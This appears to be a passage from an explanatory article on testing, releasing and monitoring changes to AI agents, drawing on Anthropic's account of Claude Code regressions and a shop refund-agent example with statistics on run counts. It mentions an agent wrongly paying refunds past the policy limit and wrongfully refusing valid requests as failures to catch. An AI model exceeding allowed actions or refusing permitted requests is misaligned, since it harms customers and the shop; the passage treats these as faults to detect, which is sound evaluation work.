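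The memory bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, and a typical test never pauses that long. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One of them suppressed it in most sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The company took over a week to find the cause. A test that pauses for an hour, or moves the clock forward, and then continues for several turns could have revealed the bug if those experiments had been switched off.

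The length limits described at the beginning had passed weeks of testing before a broader set of tests revealed a 3% drop. Anthropic found it by removing lines from the prompt one at a time. The account doesn't include the number of runs or the original score. If the score fell from 90% to 87%, the calculation above suggests that detecting the drop reliably would take about 1,770 independent runs of each version. A small test set would probably have missed it even with the right kind of tasks.

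Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. Anthropic says the complaints were hard at first to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Users had some of the best evidence. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her analysis, but it closely matches the symptoms she described. Such a shift can show up in recorded tool calls even if the final test score barely changes.

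Anthropic now plans to run a broader set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt, and to measure the effect of individual lines. Changes that might reduce quality will first go through a trial period and then reach users gradually. More staff will use the public version. These measures address the narrow tests and the differences between internal and public versions. They would not by themselves have covered idle sessions unless someone had thought to test them.

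### Deciding whether to release

The developer should write the release rule before seeing the results. Otherwise it is too easy to explain away a failure or rerun the tests until they pass.

Some failures should block a release even if they happen only once. The date check inside the shop's payment tools is ordinary code and should never allow a refund on day 45. If the agent pays such a refund in a single test run, there is a way around the check, and the developer doesn't need a statistical test to know that. Blocking a release over one failure would be too strict for behaviour that depends on the model's judgement, such as recognising an upset customer.

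For that kind of behaviour, the rule should set the largest acceptable drop, called $\delta$ earlier. A test that finds "no significant difference" doesn't show that the drop is smaller than $\delta$, because a small test rarely finds a significant difference. Suppose the old and new versions both pass 90% of 200 independent runs. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in their success rates is

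$$0 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.9 \times 0.1}{200}} \approx \pm 5.9\ \text{percentage points}.$$

The new version could still be up to 5.9 points worse. If the shop tolerates a drop of only three points, it needs about 770 runs of each version, even when their observed scores are equal. A paired comparison may need fewer. If the shop can't do enough runs, the result is inconclusive, and it can either release the change to a small share of customers or keep the old version.

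Zhou recommends two intermediate steps for high-risk systems. In a shadow deployment, the new version receives real requests, and the developer records its proposed actions without carrying them out. In a limited rollout, a few users get the new version, and the developer decides beforehand which results will end the trial. The framework comes from existing research and practical experience rather than an experiment, so there is no evidence of how many failures these steps prevent. For the shop, a shadow deployment would show whether the agent tries to pay on old orders, but not how customers respond when it refuses.

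### Monitoring after release

A limited rollout is useful only if someone can detect the failure. If a new fault affects 1% of conversations, about 300 conversations give a 95% chance that at least one contains it. To find wrongful refunds without reading every conversation, the shop can run a daily query that lists every payment to a customer for an order bought more than 30 days earlier. The query should include store credit, discount codes and anything else of value.

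Wrongful refusals are harder to count because no money is paid out. The shop could compare refused requests with the purchase dates and have staff read a random sample of the conversations. Zhou suggests monitoring refusal rates, user feedback and the kinds of questions people ask, and regularly rerunning selected tests on the live system. A change in the refusal rate can help the developer decide where to look, although it may only mean that customers have started asking for different things.

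The Claude Code case is a reason to record the model, prompt version and harness version of every run, and to compare results for groups of sessions as well as for all sessions together. A fault that occurs only in sessions idle for an hour has little effect on the overall average, even if it has a large effect on those sessions. The developer should also be able to restore the previous version quickly, including its prompt and tool descriptions. When monitoring finds a new failure, the developer can add the recording of it to the test suite.

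### When to retire an old rule or test

Old prompt rules can conflict with newer ones, and old tests use up runs. Rules and tests need different standards for removal, because removing a rule changes the agent's behaviour, whereas a test only affects what the developer will notice.

A developer can retire a prompt rule when the agent does equally well without it. Three clean runs, as in the replay of five old failures described earlier, are far too few to show this. If the failure is acceptable at most 1% of the time, the developer needs about 300 clean runs without the rule, preferably spread over several variants. Even then, a rule against a rare but severe failure may be worth keeping. Anthropic now limits prompt changes meant for one model to that model, which makes them easier to remove when the model is replaced.

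Developers should keep the test for the old failure after removing the rule, even if it has passed many times, because only that test will show whether the failure returns. If running it after every edit costs too much, they can run it only before releases. They can delete a test when the agent can no longer do what the test checks, or when another test fails in all the same circumstances.

If the specification changes, the developer should correct the test instead of deleting it. Suppose the shop extends its refund limit from 30 days to 60. The customer who bought a lamp 45 days ago is now entitled to a refund, so the old test would fail an agent that behaves correctly. Zhang and colleagues warn that their suite detects changes from earlier behaviour but can't be used to judge whether that behaviour was right, so someone should recheck the expected results whenever the policy changes.
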